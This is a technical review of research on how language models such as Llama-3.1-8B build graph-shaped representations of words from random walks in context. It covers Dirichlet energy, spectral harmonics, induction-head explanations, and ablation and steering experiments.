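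The grid in the plots has wide spacing in the middle and narrow spacing at the edges. Park and colleagues attribute this to how often the walk visits each node. A long walk visits each node in proportion to its number of neighbours, so each of the four inner nodes comes up twice as often as a corner. The layout therefore reflects word frequency as well as the graph.

Park and colleagues cite neuroscience studies that found something similar in people. Participants saw random walks over a graph of images, and brain scans then showed a structured representation of the graph in the hippocampal-entorhinal region.

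### Dirichlet energy

Park and colleagues also measured how close neighbouring nodes were in the full space, not just in the plots. If $h_i$ is the class mean for node $i$, and $A_{ij}$ is 1 when nodes $i$ and $j$ share an edge and 0 otherwise, the Dirichlet energy is

$$E = \sum_{i,j} A_{ij}\,\lVert h_i - h_j \rVert^2$$

The sum runs over ordered pairs, so it counts every edge twice. Low energy means that neighbours in the graph have similar vectors.

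Suppose four words form a ring, apple–bird–cup–door–apple, and sit in that order on a circle of radius one, at $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$, $(-1,0)$ and $(0,-1)$. Each edge has a squared length of 2, so the four edges add up to 8. The energy counts each edge twice, which gives 16. If "apple" and "bird" swap places, the apple–bird and cup–door edges keep their squared length of 2, but bird–cup and door–apple now cross the circle and have a squared length of 4. The sum becomes 12, and the energy rises to 24.

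The energy also falls when the whole layout shrinks, and it reaches zero if every word has the same vector. Dividing the energy by the same sum over all pairs, whether or not they share an edge, removes the effect of size. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, 2026) normalises the energy this way.

| Layout of the four words | Energy | Energy divided by the sum over all pairs |
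|---|---|---|
| In ring order | 16 | 0.50 |
| Two neighbours swapped | 24 | 0.75 |
| In ring order, half the size | 4 | 0.50 |
| All at one point | 0 | undefined |

In Llama-3.1-8B, the energy fell as the context grew but never reached zero, so the vectors had not collapsed to a point. Park and colleagues also ruled out a collapse as the explanation by repeating the analysis after centring the vectors and dividing by their standard deviation. The results were similar but noisier, especially for rings.

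### Accuracy and its two phases

Park and colleagues score the predictions by rule-following accuracy, the total probability that the model gives to valid neighbours. Suppose part of the graph runs apple–car–bird–water and the current word is "car". If the model gives "apple" a probability of 0.5 and "bird" 0.3, its accuracy is 0.8. It would score 1 if it gave "apple" all the probability, so a model can score highly without predicting every neighbour. A model that spread its probability evenly over the words in use would score about 0.2 on the 16-node grid or the 10-node ring.

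Accuracy rose in two phases, slowly at first and then much more steeply, when plotted against context length on a logarithmic scale. Park and colleagues fitted two straight lines to the curve and took the point where the lines met as the transition, which came at about 26 examples for the 16-node grid and 13 for the 10-node ring. The transition came later in larger graphs, and for square and hexagonal grids its position followed a power law in the size of the graph. The two phases appeared at every size tested, up to 361 nodes for square grids and 1,000 for rings.

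The fit shows a change of slope, not a jump, although they describe the change as sudden. The logarithmic scale can also make a quantity that rises quickly at first and then levels off look flat at the start, because the first few examples take up so much of the axis.

The energy reached its minimum shortly before accuracy began to rise quickly. Park and colleagues infer that the model first learns the graph's structure and that this reorganisation then allows it to make valid predictions. The energy curves support this order better than the plots do, since the grid at layer 26 was still becoming clearer between 200 and 1,400 tokens, long after the rapid rise in accuracy.

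The order in which the two changes appear is also weak evidence that one causes the other. The same attention heads could both change the word vectors and produce the predictions, with the effect on the vectors becoming visible earlier. Preliminary interventions by Park and colleagues suggest that the layout has some influence on the output, but its causal role is still disputed.

### Results on other models

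Park and colleagues found similar results in the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B, in Llama-3.2-1B, and in the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma-2. In every model and on every graph, the energy reached its minimum before accuracy started to improve.

However, the layout did not always appear in the same layer or components. The plots for grids and honeycombs come from the last layer, but those for rings come from earlier layers, and in Llama-3.2-1B the ring appeared in the second and third components instead of the first two. Being able to choose where to look makes a ring easier to find. This is a good reason to rely on the energy, which uses all the dimensions instead of chosen components.

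Lepori and colleagues replicated the main result in the newer models Gemma-3 (4, 12 and 27 billion parameters) and OLMo-2 (13 billion), using square grids and straight lines with 16 or 25 nodes. In addition to energy, they measured the correlation, across pairs of words, between the distance between the words' vectors and the number of steps between the words on the graph. Energy can be low when neighbours are close even if the rest of the layout is wrong, but a high correlation also requires distant nodes to be far apart.

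The layouts generally matched the graph better as the context grew, but for some combinations of model and graph, the structure appeared early and then degraded. Lepori and colleagues also found that models often failed to use the structure in a later task, even when it was present in their vectors.

### When the words already have an order

Unlike the words in the grid experiment, the days of the week already have strong relations to one another. Engels and colleagues had shown in 2024 that language models represent the days in a circle, in calendar order. Park and colleagues shuffled the seven days into a new ring that linked days which are not neighbours in the calendar, and gave Llama-3.1-8B random pairs from this ring.

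At layer 21, the first two principal components still showed the days in a circle in calendar order. The links of the new ring, drawn in that plane, cross the circle and form a star. The prompt had added a second arrangement in the third and fourth components, which showed the days in the order of the new ring.

A simplified example shows how the two can coexist. Suppose the prompt links each day to the day two places later: Monday to Wednesday, Wednesday to Friday, and so on. Let each day's vector consist of a point on a calendar circle of radius $a$ in one plane, and a point on a circle in the new order, with radius $b$, in a plane at right angles to it. The energy for the new ring, divided by the sum over all pairs, is then

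$$\frac{34.2\,a^2 + 10.5\,b^2}{98\,(a^2 + b^2)}$$

With only the calendar circle, the energy is 0.35. Adding a new circle half as large lowers it to 0.30, even though the calendar circle is unchanged. As long as $a$ is larger than $b$, the calendar circle comes first in PCA. Park and colleagues calculated the real model's energy separately in the two planes and found that the drop was in the third and fourth components.

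The model's predictions changed more completely than the layout. At first, the model predicted days next to each other in the calendar. This tendency dropped sharply after a few examples, then faded slowly as the model came to follow the new ring. So the structure with the largest variance no longer determined the predictions, which fits Guda's results on the axes of greatest variation.

### Could the model simply be copying?

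A model can do well at graph tracing without any map of the graph. If "sand" followed "milk" earlier in the walk, then "sand" is a valid answer the next time "milk" appears. An induction circuit makes this kind of prediction. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) uses a two-step task because copying a neighbour from the walk is enough to solve a one-step task.

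Park and colleagues tested the idea with two copying baselines. The first assumes that the model answers perfectly once the current word has appeared in the context, and scores zero before that. If the context consists of $l$ words drawn at random from $n$, the expected accuracy is

$$p_1 = 1 - \left(\frac{n-1}{n}\right)^l$$

The second baseline requires the word to have appeared at least twice:

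$$p_2 = p_1 - \frac{l}{n}\left(\frac{n-1}{n}\right)^{l-1}$$

For a 25-node graph, the two baselines give 0.64 and 0.26 after 25 words, and 0.98 and 0.91 after 100. Park and colleagues compared them with Llama's accuracy on a 25-node grid and a 50-node ring. Neither baseline matched the slow and fast phases in Llama's accuracy, so they concluded that memorisation could not explain the model's performance. They added that copying would not explain why the representations reorganise, but later work disputes this.

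The comparison rules out only two kinds of copying. Both baselines switch from complete failure to perfect success after a fixed number of appearances. An attention head may instead copy more reliably each time a pair recurs, which would produce a slower rise. The formulas also assume independent draws with equal probabilities, whereas a walk on a grid often returns to a node it has just left and visits inner nodes more often than corners.

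On hexagonal lattices with 48 to 286 nodes, accuracy was generally below both baselines. Park and colleagues suggest that the model may use a different process on these lattices. But imperfect copying would also put accuracy below a baseline that assumes perfect copying.

Testing transitions that never occurred in the prompt gives stronger evidence against simple copying. *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* (2026) uses a walk on a hidden 4×4 grid, where each node produces one of four words at random, and withholds some transitions until the test. The model still gave higher logits to words from neighbouring nodes than to words from other nodes. A circuit that only repeats what followed the same word before could not do this, though one that also matches words used in similar contexts perhaps could.

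### The percolation hypothesis

Park and colleagues offer a hypothesis for the transition in accuracy, based on a problem in physics called bond percolation. In this problem, a graph starts with no edges and gains them one at a time. The nodes form many small clusters at first. In a large grid, most of the nodes join into a single cluster once the share of edges passes a threshold. Under this hypothesis, the steep phase begins when the model has picked up enough edges to connect most of the graph.

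The Dirichlet energy provides the link to geometry. Suppose the known edges divide 16 words into two separate clusters of eight. Placing one cluster's words at $+1$ and the other's at $-1$ gives an energy of zero, because no edge runs between the clusters. This layout separates the clusters but doesn't show how the words are arranged within them. With more clusters there are more layouts of this kind, and they would take up the leading principal components. The lowest-energy layout, apart from one that puts every word at the same point, has to reflect the graph's shape only when the graph is connected. Park and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, PCA then recovers that shape.

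Park and colleagues call the analogy loose. Percolation theory describes very large graphs, and the threshold is less sharp in small ones. The researchers say that a proper test of how the transition shifts with graph size would need graphs whose sizes differ by at least a factor of 100, but their square grids ranged only from 16 to 361 nodes.

The way they generated the prompts raises another difficulty. A random walk always continues from the node it has just reached, so the edges in a single walk can never form separate clusters. Clusters could arise only if the model failed to learn some of the edges or forgot them. The random pairs on the ring are closer to bond percolation, because each pair is drawn independently. But removing any two edges splits a ring in two, so most of a large ring becomes connected only when nearly every edge is present. Percolation on a ring should therefore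 look different from percolation on a grid, yet accuracy rises in two phases on both.

### Models that reuse their layers

Most work on graph tracing uses models in which every layer has its own weights from the start of training. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile and colleagues, October 2026) compares such models with two kinds that reuse computations. A depth-grown model starts with few layers and adds more during training by copying some of them. For instance, copying the middle four layers of an eight-layer model gives the order 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, and the copies then train independently. A looped model runs the same block of layers, with the same weights, more than once for each prediction.

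Kapl and colleagues test graph tracing on 3×3 and 4×4 grids, using models based on designs with 360 million, 1.7 billion and 3 billion parameters. In each of 200 trials, they assign frequent nouns to the nodes anew and run a walk from every starting node. The score is again the total probability the model assigns to valid neighbours. For comparison, they count how often the current word has already appeared once or twice with a word after it. They count this in the walks themselves, so they don't have to assume independent draws as the earlier baselines did.

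Kapl and colleagues base their conclusions about layer reuse on their other tests of in-context learning. With 3 billion parameters, the grown and looped models predicted early tokens in a text less accurately than the ordinary model but improved more with additional context. The grown model caught up at around the 1,000th token and then did better, while the looped model, which has fewer separate weights, remained behind. In a separate experiment with small models, grown and looped models both predicted sequences from unfamiliar artificial languages more accurately than the ordinary model.

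Induction heads seem to account for part of this. Ten of the twelve strongest induction heads in the large grown model trace back through copying to two heads that were already induction heads before the first expansion. When Kapl and colleagues replaced the outputs of many induction heads with their averages, few-shot performance fell more in the grown and looped models than in the ordinary one.

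Layer reuse might also help with one-step graph tracing, since induction heads can solve that task by copying. But each model in these language comparisons came from a single training run, so some of the differences may be due to chance. The graph-tracing score also measures only the predictions, so a higher score in a grown or looped model would not show that its word vectors form a better grid.

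## How mixing neighbouring words produces the graph's shape

An attention head that only copies information from the previous word can give a model's word vectors the shape of a graph. In a random walk on the graph, the word before "apple" is always one of its neighbours, so the head mixes neighbouring words' vectors and makes them more alike. Breaking the layout down into the graph's harmonics, which are wave patterns over its nodes, helps explain why this mixing produces a ring or a grid. These waves run across the graph's words, not along the text or from layer to layer.

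### Harmonics and spectral embedding

Give each node $i$ of a graph a single number $x_i$. In matrix form, the Dirichlet energy of this pattern is

$$E(x) = 2\,x^\top L x, \qquad L = D - A$$

where $A$ records which nodes share an edge and $D$ is a diagonal matrix that lists how many neighbours each node has. The matrix $L$ is the graph Laplacian. Among patterns of length one, the lowest energy belongs to $z^{(1)}$, which gives every node the same value and has an energy of zero. The next harmonic, $z^{(2)}$, has the lowest energy of all patterns at right angles to $z^{(1)}$, then $z^{(3)}$ has the lowest energy at right angles to both, and so on. All of them are eigenvectors of $L$. The early harmonics change slowly from one node to the next, and the late ones change abruptly.

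On a ring of ten nodes, the harmonics are the sines and cosines

$$\cos\frac{2\pi k i}{10}, \qquad \sin\frac{2\pi k i}{10}$$

where $k$ is the number of full waves that fit around the ring. There is one constant pattern ($k=0$), a sine and cosine pair for each $k$ from 1 to 4, and one pattern that alternates between plus and minus ($k=5$). At length one, the energy is $4 - 4\cos(2\pi k/10)$, which is 0.76 for the slowest pair and 8 for the alternating pattern.

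A spectral embedding places node $i$ at the point $(z^{(2)}_i, z^{(3)}_i)$. For the ring, these points lie on a circle. For a 4×4 grid, one harmonic decreases across the columns and the other decreases down the rows, so the points form a grid. Its columns sit at 0.92, 0.38, −0.38 and −0.92, up to a common scale, so the middle gap is about 40% wider than the outer ones. Park and colleagues attributed the wide middle of their plotted grid to how often the walk visits each node, but the harmonics produce a wide middle even when every node is weighted equally.

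### When PCA shows the slowest harmonics

Park and colleagues prove that PCA recovers the spectral embedding if the word vectors have the lowest possible energy under certain constraints. Stack the $n$ word vectors, each with $d$ coordinates, into a matrix $H$. The singular value decomposition splits $H$ into patterns over the words, $u_k$, each with a size $\sigma_k$ and its own direction in the residual stream. The total energy is then

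$$E(H) = \sum_k \sigma_k^2\, E(u_k)$$

Suppose we require $\sigma_k \ge \epsilon_k$ for $s$ positive numbers $\epsilon_1 > \epsilon_2 > \dots > \epsilon_s$, with $s$ smaller than both $n$ and $d$. If $H$ has the lowest energy that these constraints allow, its principal components are $z^{(2)}, z^{(3)}, \dots, z^{(s)}$, in that order. Setting $s = 3$ is therefore enough to get the two components of a plot.

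Suppose the minimum sizes on the ten-node ring are 3, 2 and 1. The lowest-energy arrangement gives size 3 to the constant pattern and sizes 2 and 1 to the slowest pair, for a total energy of $9 \cdot 0 + 4 \cdot 0.76 + 1 \cdot 0.76 = 3.8$. Giving the constant pattern the smallest size would raise the energy to 9.9. PCA then subtracts the mean, which removes the constant pattern and leaves the slowest pair as the largest patterns.

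Without the minimum sizes, setting every vector to zero would minimize the energy. On rings and square grids, $z^{(2)}$ and $z^{(3)}$ have the same energy, so the theorem determines them only up to a rotation. In Llama-3.1-8B, the absolute cosine between each of the first two components and the matching harmonic was about 0.95 on the grid, 0.93 to 0.94 on the ring and 0.75 on the honeycomb. Two random patterns over 16 words would typically have an absolute cosine of about 0.2.

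The fit is good, but the theorem assumes that the vectors already have low energy. Park and colleagues suggest that the model implicitly minimises energy, but they do not identify which components would do this.

### One round of mixing

*In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* (Arditi, 2026), a post in the ICLR Blogposts track, proposes a simpler mechanism, in which previous-token heads mix the vectors of neighbouring words. Over a long walk, each neighbour of "apple" comes before it about equally often. The class mean for "apple" therefore contains the word's own vector plus roughly the average of its neighbours' vectors.

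To test whether this is enough, Arditi assigned each node of a 4×4 grid a random vector $e_i$ with 4,096 coordinates, the width of Llama-3.1-8B's residual stream, and applied one step of mixing:

$$\tilde e_i = e_i + \frac{1}{|\mathcal{N}(i)|}\sum_{j \in \mathcal{N}(i)} e_j$$

Here $\mathcal{N}(i)$ is the set of neighbours of node $i$. PCA of the original vectors showed a shapeless cloud. After one step, it showed a clear grid, even though the toy model is untrained and makes no predictions.

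Individual vectors in Llama also fit the idea. Arditi projected the vectors from the last 200 positions of a 1,400-token walk onto the plane of the class means. Vectors for "math" tended to lie between the mean for "math" and the mean for the preceding word, whether that was "plane" or "egg".

An independent replication supplies another piece of evidence. Ransome (2026), in *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?*, compared the planes that PCA found in repeated runs. They were very similar when the same words stayed in the same places on the grid, but barely aligned when the same words moved to new places. The toy model predicts this, because the direction for the slowest harmonic is proportional to

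$$\sum_i z^{(2)}_i e_i$$

Moving the words changes the weight on each word's vector, which changes the direction. This result is evidence against the idea that the model represents every grid in one fixed plane. But it would also be consistent with any process that builds the layout from the words' own vectors, so it isn't evidence for previous-token heads in particular.

### A ring of ten words

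On the ten-node ring, each word receives half of each neighbour's vector. Averaging the two neighbours of a cosine wave gives the same wave, scaled by $\cos(2\pi k/10)$, because

$$\tfrac12\left[\cos(\theta - \phi) + \cos(\theta + \phi)\right] = \cos\theta\cos\phi$$

The same holds for sines. Adding the word's own vector means that one step of mixing multiplies harmonic $k$ by $1 + \cos(2\pi k/10)$.

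Random vectors contain all the harmonics in equal amounts, on average. After PCA subtracts the mean, nine remain, so the slowest pair starts with two ninths of the expected variance. One step of mixing raises its share to about 60%:

| Waves around the ring | Multiplier per step | Share at start | After 1 step | After 2 steps | After 5 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (pair) | 1.81 | 22.2% | 59.5% | 77.2% | 96.2% |
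| 2 (pair) | 1.31 | 22.2% | 31.2% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
| 3 (pair) | 0.69 | 22.2% | 8.7% | 1.6% | under 0.1% |
| 4 (pair) | 0.19 | 22.2% | 0.7% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 5 (single) | 0 | 11.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The first step also halves the expected Dirichlet energy. The energy divided by the sum over all pairs of words falls from 0.22 to 0.09. Because simple averaging lowers the energy, falling energy is weak evidence that the model searches for a low-energy layout.

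Further steps make the circle cleaner but also shrink it relative to the constant pattern, which all the words share. Each step doubles the constant pattern but multiplies the slowest pair by only 1.81, so after 20 steps the circle's relative size would be about 13% of what it was originally. A PCA plot doesn't show this shrinkage because it leaves out the mean.

The mix also needs to include the word's own vector. If each word received only its neighbours' average, mixing would multiply harmonic $k$ by $\cos(2\pi k/10)$, so the alternating pattern ($k=5$) would flip sign at every step and never fade. Square grids have the same problem because their nodes can be coloured like a chessboard, with neighbours always in different colours.

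In the ring experiment by Park and colleagues, the prompt consisted of random pairs of neighbours instead of a walk. The second word of each pair follows a neighbour, but the first follows an unrelated word from the previous pair, so only about half of the mixing is between neighbours. The multiplier becomes $1 + \tfrac12\cos(2\pi k/10)$, and one step raises the share of the slowest pair of modes to 44%. A ring should therefore be harder to see in such prompts than in a walk.

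The same arithmetic helps explain the weekday experiment, in which the calendar circle stayed dominant while a second ring appeared in later components. Suppose, again, that the prompt links each day to the day two places later. One trip around the new ring then goes twice around the calendar, so the calendar circle is the new ring's second harmonic. One full step of mixing multiplies the calendar circle by 0.78 and the new ring's slowest pair by 1.62. If the calendar circle starts four times as large as the new ring, it is still almost twice as large after one step, and they are about equal after two steps.

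### Convergence over the prompt and across layers

A real model has many layers, and its heads can attend to words much further back than the previous one. *Provable Low-Frequency Bias of In-Context Learning of Representations* (Yang, Tanaka and Hu, 2025) analyses repeated mixing in such a model. Its theory describes a double convergence, first over the length of the prompt and then across layers. Yang and Tanaka had also worked on the graph-tracing study.

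For the first part, suppose that the vectors for each word in some layer approach a fixed vector $z_x$, which depends only on the word $x$. The theory requires the distance at position $k$ to be at most $\gamma/\sqrt{k}$ for some constant $\gamma$, so the limit halves when the position quadruples. It also requires each attention head to follow two rules. The head must not give too much weight to early positions, and it must attend only to a set of words $f(x)$ that depends on the current word, in proportion to how often those words have appeared. With very high probability, the head's outputs then also approach a fixed vector for each word, namely

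$$z'_x = \frac{1}{S_x}\sum_{y \in f(x)} \pi_y\, z_y$$

where $\pi_y$ is the long-run share of the walk spent at word $y$, and $S_x$ is the total of these shares over the words in $f(x)$. If $f(x)$ is the set of neighbours, this is Arditi's neighbour average with extra weight on words that appear often.

The second part follows these fixed vectors through the layers. Yang and colleagues assume that each layer's attention is a mixture of four types: attention to the same word, to its neighbours, to all words, and to the first token of the prompt. The last two types add the same vector to every word, so they affect only the constant pattern. If $\rho_A$ and $\rho_B$ are the shares of the first two types, attention multiplies each remaining harmonic by

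$$\rho_A + \rho_B\,\lambda$$

where $\lambda$ is close to one for slow harmonics and lower, or negative, for fast ones. Adding the residual connection changes this to $1 + \rho_A + \rho_B\lambda$. The toy model is the special case in which all attention goes to neighbours.

In the main theorem, the ratio between the fast and slow parts of the word vectors goes to zero as first the prompt length and then the number of layers go to infinity. If every layer reduces the ratio by at least a fraction $\epsilon$, then after $L$ layers it is at most $(1-\epsilon)^{L-1}$ times its starting value. With $\epsilon = 0.1$ and 32 layers, this bound is about 4% of the starting value.

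The theorem rests on strong assumptions. It takes the attention patterns as given, whereas a real model computes them from the same vectors that the theory describes. The main version also omits residual connections and normalisation, which Yang and colleagues discuss separately. MLPs may transform the vectors as long as they do not amplify the fast harmonics enough to cancel the effect of attention. This limit is tight in the ten-node example, where mixing favours the slowest pair over the next by a factor of only 1.38. A linear map that stretched some directions more than 1.38 times as much as others would void the guarantee, though the slow harmonics might still dominate in practice.

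### How the theory compares with Llama

Yang and colleagues checked the assumption about attention in Llama-3.1-8B. On average across heads, more than 72% of the attention weight went to the same word, its neighbours or the first token. This supports the classification less strongly than it may seem, because attention to the first token doesn't bring neighbours together, and a head that spread its attention evenly over a long walk on a 4×4 grid would still put about 28% on the same word or its neighbours.

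Yang and colleagues also compared the layouts by eye. The second and third harmonics of their weighted graph closely resembled the first two principal components of the model's vectors at positions 2,360 to 2,560. The weighted graph gives more weight to edges between frequently visited words, which they consider the real cause of the narrow spacing at the edges of the grid. However, the ordinary harmonics already have narrow outer gaps, so the spacing alone is not strong evidence for the weights.

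Yang and colleagues also tracked the energy across layers, after scaling the set of word vectors to the same total size at each layer. The total energy fell while the energy in the slowest harmonics rose. The total never reaches zero because the model loses fast patterns but keeps slow ones, which still have some energy. Yang and colleagues also use this result to explain how a prompt can override a word's usual meaning, since any part of that meaning that varies quickly over the new graph fades.

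However, Arditi's plot of individual vectors does not fit the convergence over context that the theory predicts. At the end of a 1,400-token walk, vectors for the same word still formed separate clusters according to the preceding word, instead of gathering around a single point. A strict previous-token head breaks the theory's rule about frequencies because it gives all its weight to one neighbour at a time. Averaging over many occurrences hides the difference, so the class means can look the same whether the model averages over the neighbours at each position or the researcher does so afterwards.

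### The prediction about noise

If the model suppresses fast harmonics, it should also tolerate errors that mainly produce fast patterns. Yang and colleagues tested this by giving each step of the walk a 1% chance of jumping to a random word. They counted, in the latest 500 tokens, the transitions between words that were not neighbours in the original graph. The input consistently had a few per 500 tokens, but such errors gradually disappeared from the model's predictions, which followed the original graph essentially every time once there was enough context.

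The result agrees with the theory, but an induction circuit would probably produce it too. A real neighbour follows "apple" far more often than any particular wrong word does, so a head that copies common successors would also favour the neighbours. The noise was also mild. A random jump replaces the neighbours' average with the average over all words, which is the same for every word. In the ten-word ring, 1% noise lowers the slowest pair's share after one step from 59.5% to 59.3%, and 20% noise lowers it only to 54%. Raising the noise and measuring the layout itself would test the theory better than counting wrong predictions.

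### Value-output matrices

The toy model adds the previous word's vector unchanged. A real attention head first multiplies it by the value-output matrix $W_O W_V$, and Arditi points out that a single head cannot copy the whole vector because this matrix has low rank.

The effect on the toy model can be large. Take the ten-word ring with random vectors of $d$ coordinates, and let $M$ be the value-output matrix. The expected variance of harmonic $k$, relative to its starting value, becomes

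$$1 + 2c_k\,\frac{\operatorname{tr} M}{d} + c_k^2\,\frac{\lVert M \rVert^2}{d}, \qquad c_k = \cos\frac{2\pi k}{10}$$

where $\operatorname{tr} M$ is the sum of the diagonal entries and $\lVert M \rVert^2$ the sum of all squared entries. Only the middle term favours slow harmonics over fast ones, because squaring $c_k$ removes its sign. For exact copying, $M$ is the identity and the formula reduces to $(1 + c_k)^2$.

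In the usual account of an induction circuit, though, the previous-token head writes into a separate subspace so that later heads can distinguish the previous word from the current one. This makes the middle term zero. If the head preserves the size of what it copies, the alternating pattern has a variance of 2 and the slowest pair only 1.65, so PCA would not show the ring first. The toy model therefore works only if the copied information partly overlaps with the directions that already represent the words.

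Low rank weakens the effect even without this problem. Suppose a head copies 128 of 4,096 dimensions perfectly and ignores the rest. One step would raise the slowest pair's share from 22.2% to 23.6%, which random variation among the vectors could easily hide. The model would need several heads, stronger outputs or many layers of mixing to produce the clear plots from Llama.

Research on oversmoothing, the tendency of token vectors to become alike in deep transformers, has run into the same question. *Anti-Oversmoothing in Deep Vision Transformers via the Fourier Domain Analysis* (2022) proves that softmax attention always acts as a low-pass filter, which removes fast variation, however the model computes the attention scores. Frequency there refers to variation across the patches of an image. But the attention weights are only one part of a layer. *Setting the Record Straight on Transformer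 Oversmoothing* (2024) analyses a simplified layer with a residual connection and finds that it multiplies each pattern by

$$1 + \lambda^H \lambda^A$$

where $\lambda^A$ is an eigenvalue of the attention matrix and $\lambda^H$ one of the value-output matrix. With $\lambda^H = 1$, this is the toy model again. With $\lambda^H = -1$, the layer would multiply the ring's slowest pair by 0.19 and the alternating pattern by 2, so attention to neighbours would make them less alike.

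The double-convergence theory does not show which case applies, because its extension to residual connections adds the attention output to the existing vector before applying any matrix. A real head transforms only the attention output.

### Two graphs in one prompt

Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, argue that local copying cannot explain the geometry that forms when a prompt mixes two graphs. They gave Llama-3.1-8B segments of walks on a grid and a ring that shared the same 16 words. When the prompt contained equal amounts of each, PCA showed both graphs, in orthogonal subspaces. They reason that a circuit that collects local transitions would produce one blended layout.

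Neighbour mixing can also keep the ring and the grid separate instead of blending them. Suppose the order of the words on the ring is unrelated to their places on the grid. A pattern that varies slowly around the ring then looks almost random on the grid, so averaging over grid neighbours nearly cancels it, while averaging over ring neighbours preserves it. The reverse holds for patterns that vary slowly across the grid. One step of mixing with both kinds of neighbours therefore strengthens the slow patterns of both graphs, and PCA can place them in different components. The right angles between the components carry no information, because principal components are always at right angles to each other.

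### Why the shape appears late

Previous-token heads work from the start of a prompt, so the toy model does not explain why the grid becomes clear only after hundreds of tokens, as Arditi acknowledges. Class means based on a few occurrences are noisy, which can explain at most part of the delay. Park and colleagues averaged over the latest 50 tokens at every prompt length, so their averages at 1,400 tokens included no more occurrences than those at 200, yet the grid was much clearer.

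The double-convergence theory does better here. As the prompt grows, heads that average over all earlier occurrences of a word's neighbours have more occurrences to average, so the mixture becomes more accurate. The theory's upper bound on the remaining error falls by a factor of about 2.6 between positions 200 and 1,400, but it is only a bound, and its constants are unknown. The theory predicts gradual improvement and doesn't give a position at which the grid should appear.

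The apparent timing of the layout also depends on how it is measured. In a ring experiment, Kowalyshyn and colleagues saw only part of the ring at 200 tokens and a clear ring at 1,400. A better match to the graph should have lowered the normalised energy, but it rose slightly with the longer context, from 0.785 to 0.828. The energy counts all dimensions, so even as the two slowest harmonics become clearer in a plot, it can rise because the other dimensions become less regular.

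The attention patterns may also change with the length of the prompt. A head that matches earlier occurrences of a word has no matches early in the prompt, and may attend to the first token until enough accumulate. Yang and colleagues' theory omits this change because it takes the patterns as given. They suggest explaining how training produces such patterns as a next step.

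## Whether the model uses the graph-shaped representation

The grid in the word vectors could help the model predict the next word, or it could just appear alongside the predictions. Park and colleagues proposed that the model arranges the words like the graph and that this arrangement lets it predict valid neighbours. Arditi argues that induction circuits make the predictions, and that the grid is a by-product of their previous-token heads, which mix each word's vector with a neighbour's. Kowalyshyn and colleagues propose that copying circuits and a representation of the graph work in parallel.

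Under all three accounts, the grid becomes clearer as accuracy improves, so observation alone can't show which is correct. Researchers have therefore intervened on attention heads, on a few chosen directions in the residual stream, and on the whole vector at one position.

### Removing attention heads

To find induction heads and previous-token heads in Llama-3.1-8B, Arditi used a string of 32 random tokens followed by an exact repeat. On this string, an induction head attends 31 positions back in the second half, and a previous-token head attends one position back throughout. Arditi ranked all 1,024 heads by how strongly they showed each pattern, then set the outputs of the top heads to zero while the model processed 1,400-token walks on the 4×4 grid. As a control, Arditi did the same to random heads that were in neither list's top 32.

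| Heads removed | Accuracy late in the walk | Grid in the PCA plot |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 0.90 | clear |
| 32 random heads | about 0.85 | not shown |
| Top 4 induction heads | about 0.60 | not shown |
| Top 32 induction heads | about 0.40 | still visible |
| Top 2 previous-token heads | below 0.60 | not shown |
| Top 32 previous-token heads | about 0.30 | disrupted |

Chance is about 0.2. Without the induction heads, accuracy still rose as the walk went on, but without the previous-token heads it levelled off.

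Removing the induction heads shows that a visible grid is not enough for accurate predictions, but it does not rule out that the model uses the grid. Induction heads might use a word's place in the grid to decide where to attend, in which case removing them would leave the grid intact but stop it from affecting predictions through those heads. The remaining accuracy could come from weaker copying heads or from some other use of the grid.

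The effect of removing the previous-token heads is even harder to interpret, because the induction heads cannot copy without them. If the previous-token heads also create the grid, removing them disrupts both the copying and the grid, so accuracy would fall whether or not any component used the grid. The experiment is good evidence that the grid and the predictions share a cause, but it can't show whether one affects the other.

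### Moving a word to another place on the graph

In an appendix, Park and colleagues report a preliminary test that changes the layout more directly. When a walk ended at "apple", for example, they changed the first two principal components of the vector at that position to match the average for another word, such as "sand", and left the rest unchanged. If the model uses these components to track its position on the graph, it should now predict neighbours of "sand". They ran the test on 1,000 contexts, using each of the other words as the target.

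| Intervention | Ring: top prediction is a neighbour of the target | Ring: probability on those neighbours | Grid: top prediction is a neighbour of the target | Grid: probability on those neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 0.20 | 17% | 0.16 |
| Random vector | 17% | 0.19 | 16% | 0.17 |
| Two components | 61% | 0.60 | 57% | 0.55 |
| Three components | 77% | 0.76 | 68% | 0.65 |

The change clearly affects the output, and Park and colleagues cautiously conclude that the components have some causal role but do not fully explain the predictions. Including a third component brings an improvement, even though two are enough to draw a ring or a grid.

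However, an induction circuit that does not use the graph-shaped representation could produce the same result. In the toy model of neighbour mixing, the directions that display the graph are weighted sums of the words' own vectors, so changing a word's coordinates along them also changes which word the vector resembles.

The ten-word ring shows how large this effect can be. Assume that the original word vectors have length one and lie at right angles to one another, and apply one step of mixing. The vector for a word then has a dot product of 1 with that word's original vector and 0 with that of the word opposite it on the ring. Now replace its two layout coordinates with the opposite word's. The dot products become

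$$1 - 0.2 \cdot 1.81 \cdot 2 = 0.28 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0 + 0.2 \cdot 1.81 \cdot 2 = 0.72$$

where 0.2 is the share of each original vector's squared length that lies in the plane, and 1.81 is the factor by which mixing enlarges the slowest pair of harmonics. The edited vector now resembles the opposite word more than the word that is actually there. An induction head that matched on these vectors would look up what followed the opposite word and copy it. It would also partly match the opposite word's neighbours, whose dot products are 0.59, so it would make some mistakes. Adding further components would make the match more exact, which may be why three worked better than two.

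### Removing the layout's directions

Ransome, writing on a personal blog, independently replicated the layout and then removed it. Ransome averaged the last four occurrences of each word instead of using a fixed window of text, and recovered the 4×4 grid and several new graphs, one of which seemed to need three dimensions.

To find the directions to remove, Ransome kept the words and their places on the grid fixed and took the first two principal components from each of ten runs. In a second PCA on these directions, three dimensions accounted for 93.3% of the variation. Removing those three dimensions reduced the average probability on valid neighbours from 89.4% to 69.5%, over ten prompts of 1,500 tokens. When a random three-dimensional subspace was removed instead, the average was 89.7%.

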